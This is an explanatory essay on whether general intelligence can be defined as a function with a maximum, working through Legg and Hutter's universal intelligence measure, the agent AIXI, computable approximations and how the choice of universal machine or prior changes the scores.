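# Can general intelligence be a well-defined function with a limit, and what would set the limit?

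## What does it mean to call general intelligence a function with a limit?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly what people can across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a narrow system, one built for a single task. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The word "general" is an attempt to name Kasparov's ability to adapt.

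People often talk about this generality as an amount. They say that one AI model has more of it than the last, and that the amount will either keep rising past the human level or flatten out somewhere. People who predict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or organisation, assume there is a lot of room above the human level, and many who dismiss the idea assume there is little. Whether either side is right depends on whether the amount has a maximum and how high it is.

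An amount needs a definition, though, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* found very little agreement on one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". An older test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or people. She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their quickly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

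Gopnik's objection still allows a score for general intelligence, but whoever defines the score has to decide how much weight to give fast learning relative to good planning. A different choice may rank a different mind highest.

### The agent, the measure and the curve

In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each permitted input. At least three things in this debate fit that description, and they are easy to confuse.

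One such function is the agent itself. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function, π, that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and outputs the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it sends back the next observation and reward. They illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. "Always guess 1" is an agent. So is a more elaborate rule that counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. The definition doesn't require an agent to be good at anything, so a rule that always guesses 0 is also an agent.

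A measure is a different kind of function, which takes an entire agent as input and outputs a score. For the coin game, an obvious measure is average winnings per round. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so "always guess 1" scores 50 cents and "always guess 0" scores 25. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ would be a bad model for a measure of machines, since it only places a person relative to a population. IQ scores would stay the same if everyone improved equally.

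Another function is the curve people draw when they discuss AI progress. Its input is time, money or computing power, and its output is a level of capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) writes it as A(t), the capability A of the best AI system at time t. The curve requires a measure of capability for its vertical axis, and Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what that measure should be.

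The meaning of "limit" depends on what "function" means. If the function is an agent, the limit would be a best agent, a rule that no other rule beats. If it is a measure, the limit would be the highest score, and if it is a curve, the level toward which the curve flattens. Evidence for one of these limits is weak evidence for the others, because several agents can share the highest score, and a curve can flatten far below the best score that any agent could get. Ord stresses that AI progress might stall in this way because of the training data, the type of hardware or the peculiarities of the system that started the process, long before it reached any limit on intelligence itself.

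### Maximum, supremum, asymptote

In the coin game, no guess about a fair coin is right more than half the time, so no agent averages more than 50 cents. An agent that always guesses 1 averages exactly that, so 50 cents is a maximum, meaning the highest score that some agent attains.

Some agents try to guess 1 but guess 0 by mistake at a fixed rate above zero. In a contest restricted to these agents, one that slips once in ten rounds averages 47.5 cents, one that slips once in a hundred averages 49.75, and one that slips once in a thousand averages 49.975. No agent reaches 50 cents, but for any lower amount, some agent averages more. This makes 50 cents the supremum for the class, the lowest level that no agent exceeds. The class has no maximum, because every agent is beaten by another that slips less often. If the agent that always guesses 1 is allowed back in, 50 cents is the maximum again.

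An asymptote describes how one quantity changes over time or with some other input. For example, a single agent that guesses 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round has an expected average of 25 cents after one round, 47.5 after ten and 49.75 after a hundred. The average keeps rising toward 50 for as long as the game lasts.

Recent work uses the terms "ceiling" and "bound" for both of the last two ideas. *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (2026) defines an "intelligence ceiling" as a supremum over the courses of development open to a stuck agent, roughly one for which no nearby change improves one thing without making another worse. On this account, the ceiling does not come from a shortage of computing power or data. It applies only to that agent, however, and does not limit an agent that starts somewhere better.

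*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains an asymptote, in a model of research where computers can do a share α of the tasks and only people can do the rest. Let L be the amount of human labour, and let σ, a number below 1, describe how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. As computing power grows without end, research capacity tends to

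L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With α and σ both at one half, the bound is 4L. Computing power equal to nine times the human labour gives 3.6L, and ninety-nine times gives 3.96L. If computers could do nine tenths of the tasks, the bound would be 100L. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the work only people can do at a given moment. It does not limit how intelligent a machine can be.

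Asymptotes are also hard to detect in advance. Ord gives the textbook equation for growth that levels off, in which capability A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K and levels off at K. If A is now 1, the current growth rate is 0.99k with a ceiling K of 100, and 0.9999k with a ceiling of 10,000. A hundredfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes today's growth by about one percent, which is too little for any real measurement of AI progress to detect. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, accept that nobody can currently forecast reliably where the ceiling on AI capability will lie.

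### Programs, complexity and priors

Some best agents exist on paper and nowhere else. Explaining how that can be takes a few ideas from the theory of computation.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed, finite table of rules. For example, a machine with very few rules can add 1 to a number written as tally marks by moving to the end of the row and writing one more mark. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any program. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is finite.

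Something is computable if a Turing machine can calculate it in finite time. The digits of √e never end, but they are computable because one short program can produce any of them. An infinite sequence of coin tosses is almost certainly not computable, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs to generate them. An agent is a function, so it may also be computable or not, and Legg and Hutter deliberately allow both kinds in their definition.

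Kolmogorov complexity, written K (unrelated to the K in Ord's equation), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal machine. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion 0s, which has very low complexity because a program of a line or two can print it. For most irregular strings of the same length, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. No program can calculate K for every object.

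A prior is the set of weights a reasoner gives to the possibilities before seeing any evidence. Intelligence tests rely on an unstated prior. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, then 58 for the fifth. Both rules fit the evidence equally well, so the preference for 10 has to come from giving simple rules more weight at the outset. Legg and Hutter make this preference exact by halving a possibility's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program, so a rule that takes twenty more bits to write down starts with about a millionth of the weight.

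### A world of tic-tac-toe and a world of chess

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or, failing that, to avoid losing. There is little room to dispute what intelligence would be in that world. Several perfect strategies exist, and simple programs find them by playing against themselves. A player who has one cannot improve further, and a faster computer would only make the same moves sooner. Intelligence in this world therefore has a maximum, which many people have reached.

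Like tic-tac-toe, chess has a perfect way to play. The rules force every game to end after finitely many moves, so in principle one can list all the final positions, mark each as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backward to the opening. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo used the finiteness of the game to prove that either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw. Nobody yet knows which is true. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that the backward search would have to cover about 10^120 possible games.

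Chess play has reached its limit in endings with up to seven pieces, for which databases now hold perfect play. Elsewhere, even very strong programs fall short of it. Perfect play from the same opening position always leads to the same result, but programs of the AlphaZero type sometimes draw and sometimes win against themselves, so they must still be making mistakes.

In Hutter's chess world, a highest level exists, and players can only get closer to it. He is less sure that it is physically out of reach. He thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player. It's also easy to invent a game too hard for a computer made of all the matter within our reach.

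Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess and possibly richer without limit, in which case intelligence may have no upper bound, "but not necessarily". To see why a bound could still exist, imagine a world that offers chess on larger and larger boards, with no largest one. If a player's score is the number of boards mastered, it has no limit, because there is always another board to learn. But if the first board is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, no player can score more than 1, and mastering the first ten boards already earns 0.999. The weights create this limit even though the supply of boards is still endless. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, also has an upper limit and gives more weight to simple tasks, and no computer can run AIXI, the agent that scores highest on it.

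A limit of this kind could be just above human intelligence or far above it. Hutter points to the progression from worms to dogs to humans, where each step seems to bring more intelligence and not merely more speed, and he sees no good argument that it stops near us. Three examples are not much to extrapolate from, and Hutter allows that people may already be close to the best possible at achieving their goals: "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out." Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, because more computing power gives machines advantages such as faster thinking, larger memories and the ability to make exact copies of themselves. That is a better argument about what large groups of AI systems could accomplish than about how intelligent one agent can be, and Genewein and colleagues make nearly the same qualification.

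### What a definition has to specify

The rules of chess settle most of what we need to know to talk about a best player. General intelligence has no such rules, so anyone who claims that it has a limit, or that it has none, needs to address five points.

- Which agents are in the running. They might be all functions from histories to actions, or only the computable ones, or only those that would fit in a computer somebody could build. Perfect play is the ceiling for chess players in general. For players that someone could build, the ceiling may be lower, and nobody knows by how much.
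- Which tasks the agents face. A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind grades AI systems on six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman". As Scientific American notes, it doesn't name the tasks, or the number of tasks that makes a system general, or a way to fix the human level for comparison. Genewein and colleagues raise the same questions (which tasks, and which humans?) and decline to pursue them, settling for an informal standard of roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.
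- What weight each task carries. Without weights there is no single ranking of agents that are good at different things, which is the difficulty behind Gopnik's children. Ord makes the same point about A(t): people who agreed on a list of capabilities would still have to agree on how to combine them.
- What resources an agent may use. Hutter asks whether, of two programs that behave identically, the faster one is more intelligent. If a measure allows unlimited time per move, the two programs tie. With one second per move they may not, and the best agent under the one rule need not be the best under the other.
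- What kind of scale the score is on. Ord observes that even complete agreement on the ranking of AI systems would leave open what numbers to attach to them. A ranking is enough to say that some agent comes first. To say that humans are close to the ceiling, or far below it, one needs distances as well.

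## Can general intelligence be written as one formula, and does the formula have a maximum?

Universal intelligence, the measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, settles all five of these points in one line. They distilled an informal definition from some 70 that psychologists and AI researchers had offered: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, this became

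Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon and the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. Every agent can compete, computable or not. The tasks are all the computable environments that pay out at most 1 in total. Simple environments count for more than complex ones, nobody limits the agent's time or memory, and the score is a single number between 0 and 1.

### What each part does

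V(π, μ) stands for "achieve goals". It is the total reward that agent π collects from environment μ, averaged over any chance events. The rewards convey the goal, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. Legg and Hutter chose this approach because building a goal into each agent would tie it to one task, and explaining the goal in words only works for agents that understand language. A chess environment might send 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to find out what earns a reward.

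The sum over E stands for "a wide range of environments". Most mathematically possible environments have no finite description and little structure to learn, so Legg and Hutter include only those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still involve chance, because a short program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter add that this restriction excludes no law of standard physics.

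The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is larger for simpler environments, much as people solving number-sequence puzzles prefer simpler rules. An environment's complexity can be very different from its difficulty. For example, a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has a small weight, even though every agent masters it.

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. To see why a limit is needed, they compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are about 900 and 936. Over an endless run both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the agents. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward in round i by γ^i for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95,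 however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any fixed horizon, some tasks require a longer one. Limiting the total instead lets each environment spread its rewards over time in its own way. The universe obviously doesn't limit rewards like this. They answer that, strictly, a separate goal system should interpret the state of the world and hand out the rewards, and the limit would apply to that system.

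Each V is therefore between 0 and 1, and Υ is finite as long as the weights have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter ensure this by measuring K on a machine for which no program is the beginning of a longer one. Tossing a coin for each bit produces a particular program of n bits with probability 2^(−n), and no run of tosses can produce two different programs, because one would have to begin with the other. The probabilities of all programs therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights, which use only the shortest program for each environment. On a machine without this property, the 2^n strings of length n could contribute a total of 1 for every n, and the sum might have no limit.

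No agent can score more than 1. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no agent can score exactly 1 either, because one of the computable environments with positive weight never gives any reward, whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter check the formula on some simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one small term in the sum. A program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because it picks up simple regularities in nearly every environment. But it considers only the next reward. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a large one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two rounds, but the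 program climbs only by chance. A version that adds up the next two rewards chooses to climb, and it generally scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that for more complicated agents, it is usually difficult to prove which of two has the higher score.

### The best agent is not the best everywhere

The ceiling is lower than the score an agent would get by doing as well as possible in every environment. A case with three environments shows why. Environments A, B and C look identical until the agent makes a single, irreversible choice between "left" and "right".

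| Environment | Weight | Reward for "left" | Reward for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.375 |

An agent that goes left scores 0.5, which is the maximum, even though it gets nothing in B and C. An agent that goes right scores 0.375, and one that chooses at random scores in between. Perfect results in all three environments would add up to 0.875, but no agent can achieve them, because an agent is a function of its history and the history before the choice is the same in all three.

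The maximum score rises if the agent gets information before it chooses. Suppose a lamp is always lit before the choice in B and C, but only half the time in A. The best agent goes right if the lamp is lit and left if it is dark, and scores 0.625. Being able to change course helps even more. If the agent chooses again in each of ten rounds, with a tenth of the reward at stake each time, it can go left once, see whether that pays, and switch if it doesn't. It then loses only a tenth of the reward in B and C and scores 0.8375. The original gap between 0.5 and 0.875 exists because the agent must choose without knowing whether it is in A, B or C, and can't correct a mistake.

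In another example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in this game the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still gets a higher Υ, because games in which the thirteenth yes is harmless are simpler and carry more weight.

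More generally, Leike and Hutter proved that every agent, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. This means that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better somewhere, the two must act differently after some history. There is then a computable environment that reproduces this history and from then on gives full reward for the original agent's action and none for any other, so the rival does worse there. Without the weights, Υ therefore could not rank any agent above another.

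### AIXI

AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, is older than the measure. It dates from 2000, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents designed around it. As an equation,

π^AIXI = arg max over π of Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where "arg max" means the agent π that makes the sum as large as possible. In words, AIXI is whichever agent can expect the most reward when it doesn't know its environment and simpler environments are more probable.

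To see how such an agent would choose an action, it helps to follow Leike and Hutter and merge all the environments into one mixture, ξ:

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(h).

Here μ(h) is the probability that environment μ produces the observations and rewards in the history h, given the agent's actions. An agent's Υ is simply its expected reward in ξ, as if someone had drawn the environment by lot at the start. After the history h, AIXI gives each environment the weight

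2^(−K(μ)) · μ(h) / ξ(h).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities using evidence. In the lamp example, a lit lamp changes the weights of A, B and C from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so "right" now brings a reward with probability 0.6. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. It needs no separate instruction to explore because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, an unfamiliar action already counts as good in this calculation if what it reveals is likely to bring more reward later.

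AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest Υ, but the existence of such an agent needs a proof, because a set of scores can have a supremum and no maximum. Suppose a button gives a reward only once, and the reward is 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses it in round n. Waiting one more round always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) notes that a best agent need not exist without a further assumption. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives sufficient conditions for one to exist: finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, and discount factors with a finite sum. Discounting solves the button problem because later rewards count for less, so waiting longer eventually lowers the score.

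The 2007 formula caps the total reward without discounting, and the button example stays within that cap. Scores under this formula have a supremum, but the existence proof for discounted rewards doesn't show that any agent attains it. In the discounted version, AIXI attains the supremum, and other agents may too, since two actions can be equally good.

An agent can have the maximal score, meaning the highest expected reward at the outset, and still never learn to act optimally. Researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how this turned out to be false for some choices of the prior. Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never find out about better actions that it avoids. Adding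 exploration can fix this, though the new agent cannot have a higher Υ than AIXI on the same weights.

### How close a computable agent can come

No program can compute AIXI's actions, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no computable agent attains the maximum. The upper limit for computable agents is therefore only a supremum, which equals the maximum for all agents.

The proof uses a table that lists the action AIXI would take after every history of up to m rounds. There are finitely many such histories, so a program can contain the whole table and then repeat some arbitrary action forever after round m. This agent does exactly what AIXI does for m rounds, so it can lose only the reward that AIXI would have collected afterwards, which approaches zero as m grows. Leike and Hutter prove this for the discounted version, in which the loss is at most the share of the total discount weight that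 falls after round m. With γ = 0.95 this share is 0.95^m, so a table for 90 rounds comes within 0.01 of the ceiling.

The argument also works for the 2007 formula. Rewards there are never negative and add up to at most 1, so in each environment the reward an agent can expect after round m tends to zero as m grows. The weights have a finite sum, so the weighted total of these losses also tends to zero. If no agent attains the maximum, one can copy an agent that comes as close to it as desired. But here no simple expression like 0.95^m determines how large the table has to be.

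The proof shows that a suitable table exists, but it doesn't help anyone build an intelligent machine because it gives no way to find that table. Even if the environment could send only two different signals per round, a table for 90 rounds would need more than 10^27 entries. Filling in the table would be even harder than storing it, because the entries are AIXI's actions and no general method can compute them.

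*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, for one particular universal machine, no computable agent stays within 1/9 of the best possible value. The proof relies on histories of every length, so the theorem concerns agents that remain nearly optimal however long they have been running. This is compatible with the table argument. The table agent is useless after round m, but it still scores well because Υ counts expected reward from the start, and little of that is left by then.

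The philosopher Ned Block used a giant table of this kind to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. His table holds answers to questions and could pass for a person in written conversation, apparently without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would score highly on their measure if it succeeded in enough environments. They care how well an agent works, even if it is "absurdly inefficient". Anyone who thinks intelligence means managing without such a table will want a different measure, which may have a different maximum.

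### An attempt to estimate the score

Υ is a weighted total over environments, and sampling is the usual way to estimate a total too large to calculate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) used sampling to build a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Long programs are less likely to come up at random, so sampling gave them less weight without anyone having to calculate K.

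Legg and Veness made several compromises to run the test. Some programs never finish, so the researchers discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90 percent stayed within that limit. They also had no way to check whether a program respected the cap on total reward, so they allowed rewards from −100 to +100 in each round and ran trials of a fixed length. One bit in each program decided whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, which gave an agent acting at random an expected score of zero.

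Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracked the average reward for each action. Three variants of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did less well in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Letting it search more possible futures consistently raised its score. Enlarging its model seemed to stop helping at some point, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

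These were small learning programs from 2011, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that the formula can produce a sensible ranking with at least one simple choice of universal machine, the only one Legg and Veness tried apart from minor variations. The results don't establish the maximum score. No agent could average more than 100 per round, but the maximum must be lower because an environment that ignores the agent's actions adds nothing when its rewards are counted once as given and once with the sign reversed. Calculating the maximum would require knowing the best possible play in all the sampled environments.

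### What has changed since 2024

The standard introduction to the theory is now *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 500-page textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024). They still call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior", but they give much more space to approximating it than Hutter's book did twenty years earlier. Their algorithms predict using context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many models that each look at a limited stretch of recent history, and plan using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures without listing them all.

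More recent papers have relaxed two of the assumptions behind the maximum. One is that every goal is a sum of rewards, as in Υ. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces this sum with any continuous utility function (roughly, one in which events in the far future make little difference) and proves that an optimal agent still exists. The maximum therefore doesn't depend on scoring agents by summed rewards.

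The other assumption is that the agent is not part of its environment. AIXI is not computable, so no computable environment can contain AIXI or another agent like it. This is a problem for a theory of agents that are supposed to live among other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a class of environments in which other universal agents can exist.

Genewein and colleagues also connect the theory to current AI systems. Recent results suggest that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and one can view training a large model to predict internet text as a limited approximation of universal prediction. They think this lends some support to the idea that present methods can achieve a lot, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Some algorithms provably get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly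 growing resources for steady gains.

They also warn that a trained language model should be compared only with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so its counterpart is the procedure for training the model. Even with the same data, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks becomes broad enough.

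### What if people scored above the machines?

Nobody knows a person's Υ. Legg and Hutter suspect that it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. Legg and Veness mention experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning, though only in small environments with at most nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of these environments favoured the algorithms.

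Legg and Hutter also consider what would follow if someone proved an upper limit on Υ for feasible machines and people scored above it. They write that this would prove that something in humans, "perhaps consciousness", is incomputable and has a practical effect on human performance. They knew of no such limit.

The table argument suggests that people could outscore every feasible machine without the brain doing anything incomputable. Computable agents as a whole have no limit below the ceiling, so a lower limit for feasible machines would have to come from restrictions on time, memory or energy. Unless a person scored exactly at the ceiling, some computable agent would score higher, even if it needed a table larger than the Earth. If people beat the feasible machines, that would show that the brain can do something those machines can't do with the resources allowed, which might be an incomputable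 process or a more efficient kind of computation.

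## Does that maximum depend on arbitrary choices in the formula?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The formula for Υ doesn't specify which machine to use. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They added that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice among natural machines.

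For K itself, the pick has a limited effect. A universal machine U can run any program written for another machine V if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates V's language into its own. For every object x, therefore,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on x. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the complexity of a billion-bit file goes up by at most a millionth of the file's length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how theorists usually deal with this: they treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

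The constant can be enormous, though. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second machine that prints this string if its input is 0. If the input is a 1 followed by a program for the ordinary machine, the second machine runs that program. It can therefore run any program the ordinary machine can by adding one bit, so it is universal. The string's probability is about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and more than a half on the second.

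### A constant in an exponent

Υ weights an environment by 2^(−K), so c extra bits of complexity divide its weight by 2^c. Ten extra bits divide the weight by about a thousand, and a 1,000-bit interpreter can change it by a factor of about 10^301.

Evidence can make up for bad weights if there is enough of it. Suppose a false environment starts with an advantage of 1,000 bits, and each observation is twice as likely in the true environment as in the false one. The two have equal weight after 1,000 observations. That delay is negligible in an endless run, but too long for an agent that plans only 20 rounds ahead.

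Pure prediction is fairly safe from this problem. The number of mistakes that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, makes on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a fixed number to that limit. This reassurance is about the long run, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that for any two predictors of this type there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that nobody can use long-run convergence to excuse the choice of machine and also use computable approximations to excuse the method's uncomputability, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

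An agent that acts is worse off than a predictor, as the earlier three-environment example shows. Here is that example with the weights reversed.

| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Reward for "left" | Reward for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with old weights | | | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Score with new weights | | | 0.125 | 0.75 |

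Going left, which was the best policy, now scores a sixth of the maximum, and the maximum has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The environments and agents are the same, and the machine has changed very little. The old weights correspond to complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and the new ones to 3, 2 and 1, so no complexity has moved by more than two bits.

If the agent has ten rounds and can switch after the first, the damage is much smaller. Under the new weights, an agent that goes right first scores 0.8625 and one that goes left first scores 0.8. The weights matter most when a choice is irreversible or there is little time to correct it.

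### How a hostile choice of machine misleads AIXI

Leike and Hutter worked out how badly the choice of prior can affect AIXI. Their main tool is a way to change a prior without losing universality. If you shrink all the weights from any universal machine by the same factor and give the freed weight to one environment of your choice, the result is still a universal prior. Universality requires only that every computable environment have some weight, so a single environment can have 99.9 percent of the total.

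Leike and Hutter prove that if agents only count rewards up to some round m, there is a machine on which every agent has the same score, so the maximum is also the minimum. Suppose the agent has two buttons. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one per round, and each bit determines whether the buttons swap functions in that round. All the combinations of swaps have equal weight, so pressing the left button is exactly as good as pressing the right one, and what happened in earlier rounds gives no clue about the next. They accept that the machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The construction also fails if the agent's life becomes longer while the machine stays the same.

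Leike and Hutter's other construction, the "dogmatic prior", also works for long lifetimes. It starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. It then adds an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever deviates, which they call going to hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment and ξ weights in the ratio 1 to ε.

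AIXI will now follow π as long as π would earn more than ε in ξ. While the agent obeys, the two parts of the prior produce identical observations with identical probabilities, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them, and the hell environment keeps a 1/(1 + ε) share of the weight. Disobeying earns nothing there and at most 1 in the remaining part, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Obeying earns whatever π would earn in ξ, so it is better.

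With ε = 0.01, for example, AIXI assigns 99 percent probability to disobedience leading to hell. If π can expect a reward of 0.05, AIXI keeps following π, even if another policy would earn 0.9 in the ordinary mixture. It never learns that disobedience doesn't lead to hell, because it would have to disobey to find out. A predictor doesn't get stuck like this because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

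Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third right, so it would do better by tossing a coin. However, an agent that considers only the next reward still succeeds at this task, because it ignores later punishment. The problem also disappears in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent's planning horizon keeps growing.

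### What this does to the scores

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy as closely as desired, including a very bad one. So for any version of Υ, some AIXI built with a different machine scores almost the minimum.

One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the weights in Υ so that it scores badly. One way is to put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while the maximum is close to 1. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, the weights can be chosen to bring its score as close to the maximum as you like.

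The choice of prior can change the gaps between agents' scores as well as their rankings. Leike and Hutter describe a prior that puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where the first action decides between heaven and hell. Under this prior, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. The prior can also lower the maximum score towards 0 by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that never gives reward.

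Legg and Veness had expected AIXI to do well whichever machine was used, provided agents could train on sample environments before the test. The 2015 theorems cover agents without this training, so they don't directly refute that expectation. But a dogmatic prior could also keep an agent from exploring during training.

Theorists usually keep only results that hold for every machine. For the discounted version of Υ, one such result is that there is a maximum below 1, which computable agents can approach but never attain. The choice of machine affects how high this maximum is and which agents are near it, but not whether it exists.

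Pareto optimality avoids the weights, but every agent satisfies it. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved the same of all other agents. The environments in their proof need only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

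One criterion that does exclude some agents, whatever the machine, requires an agent's average shortfall from the best possible result to shrink to zero over time in every computable environment. AIXI fails this test, but Leike and Hutter cite an agent with extra exploration that passes. They doubt that passing is a sign of intelligence. The agent has to try things that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even pass by walking into a trap, since acting optimally is easy once nothing good can happen any more. The test also shows only whether an agent succeeds in the infinite long run, without giving it a score.

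### Can anyone choose a fair machine?

The obvious response is to allow only natural machines. Few people would defend the machine with a million coin tosses built in, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without relying on taste.

Müller tried to do this with a random walk. His odd machine can imitate the ordinary one by reading a single bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. He reasoned that if machines imitate each other at random, the walk should spend most of its time at natural machines, and the share of time spent at each would measure how natural it is. But the walk doesn't settle into stable shares. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain has at least a 28 percent chance of never coming back.

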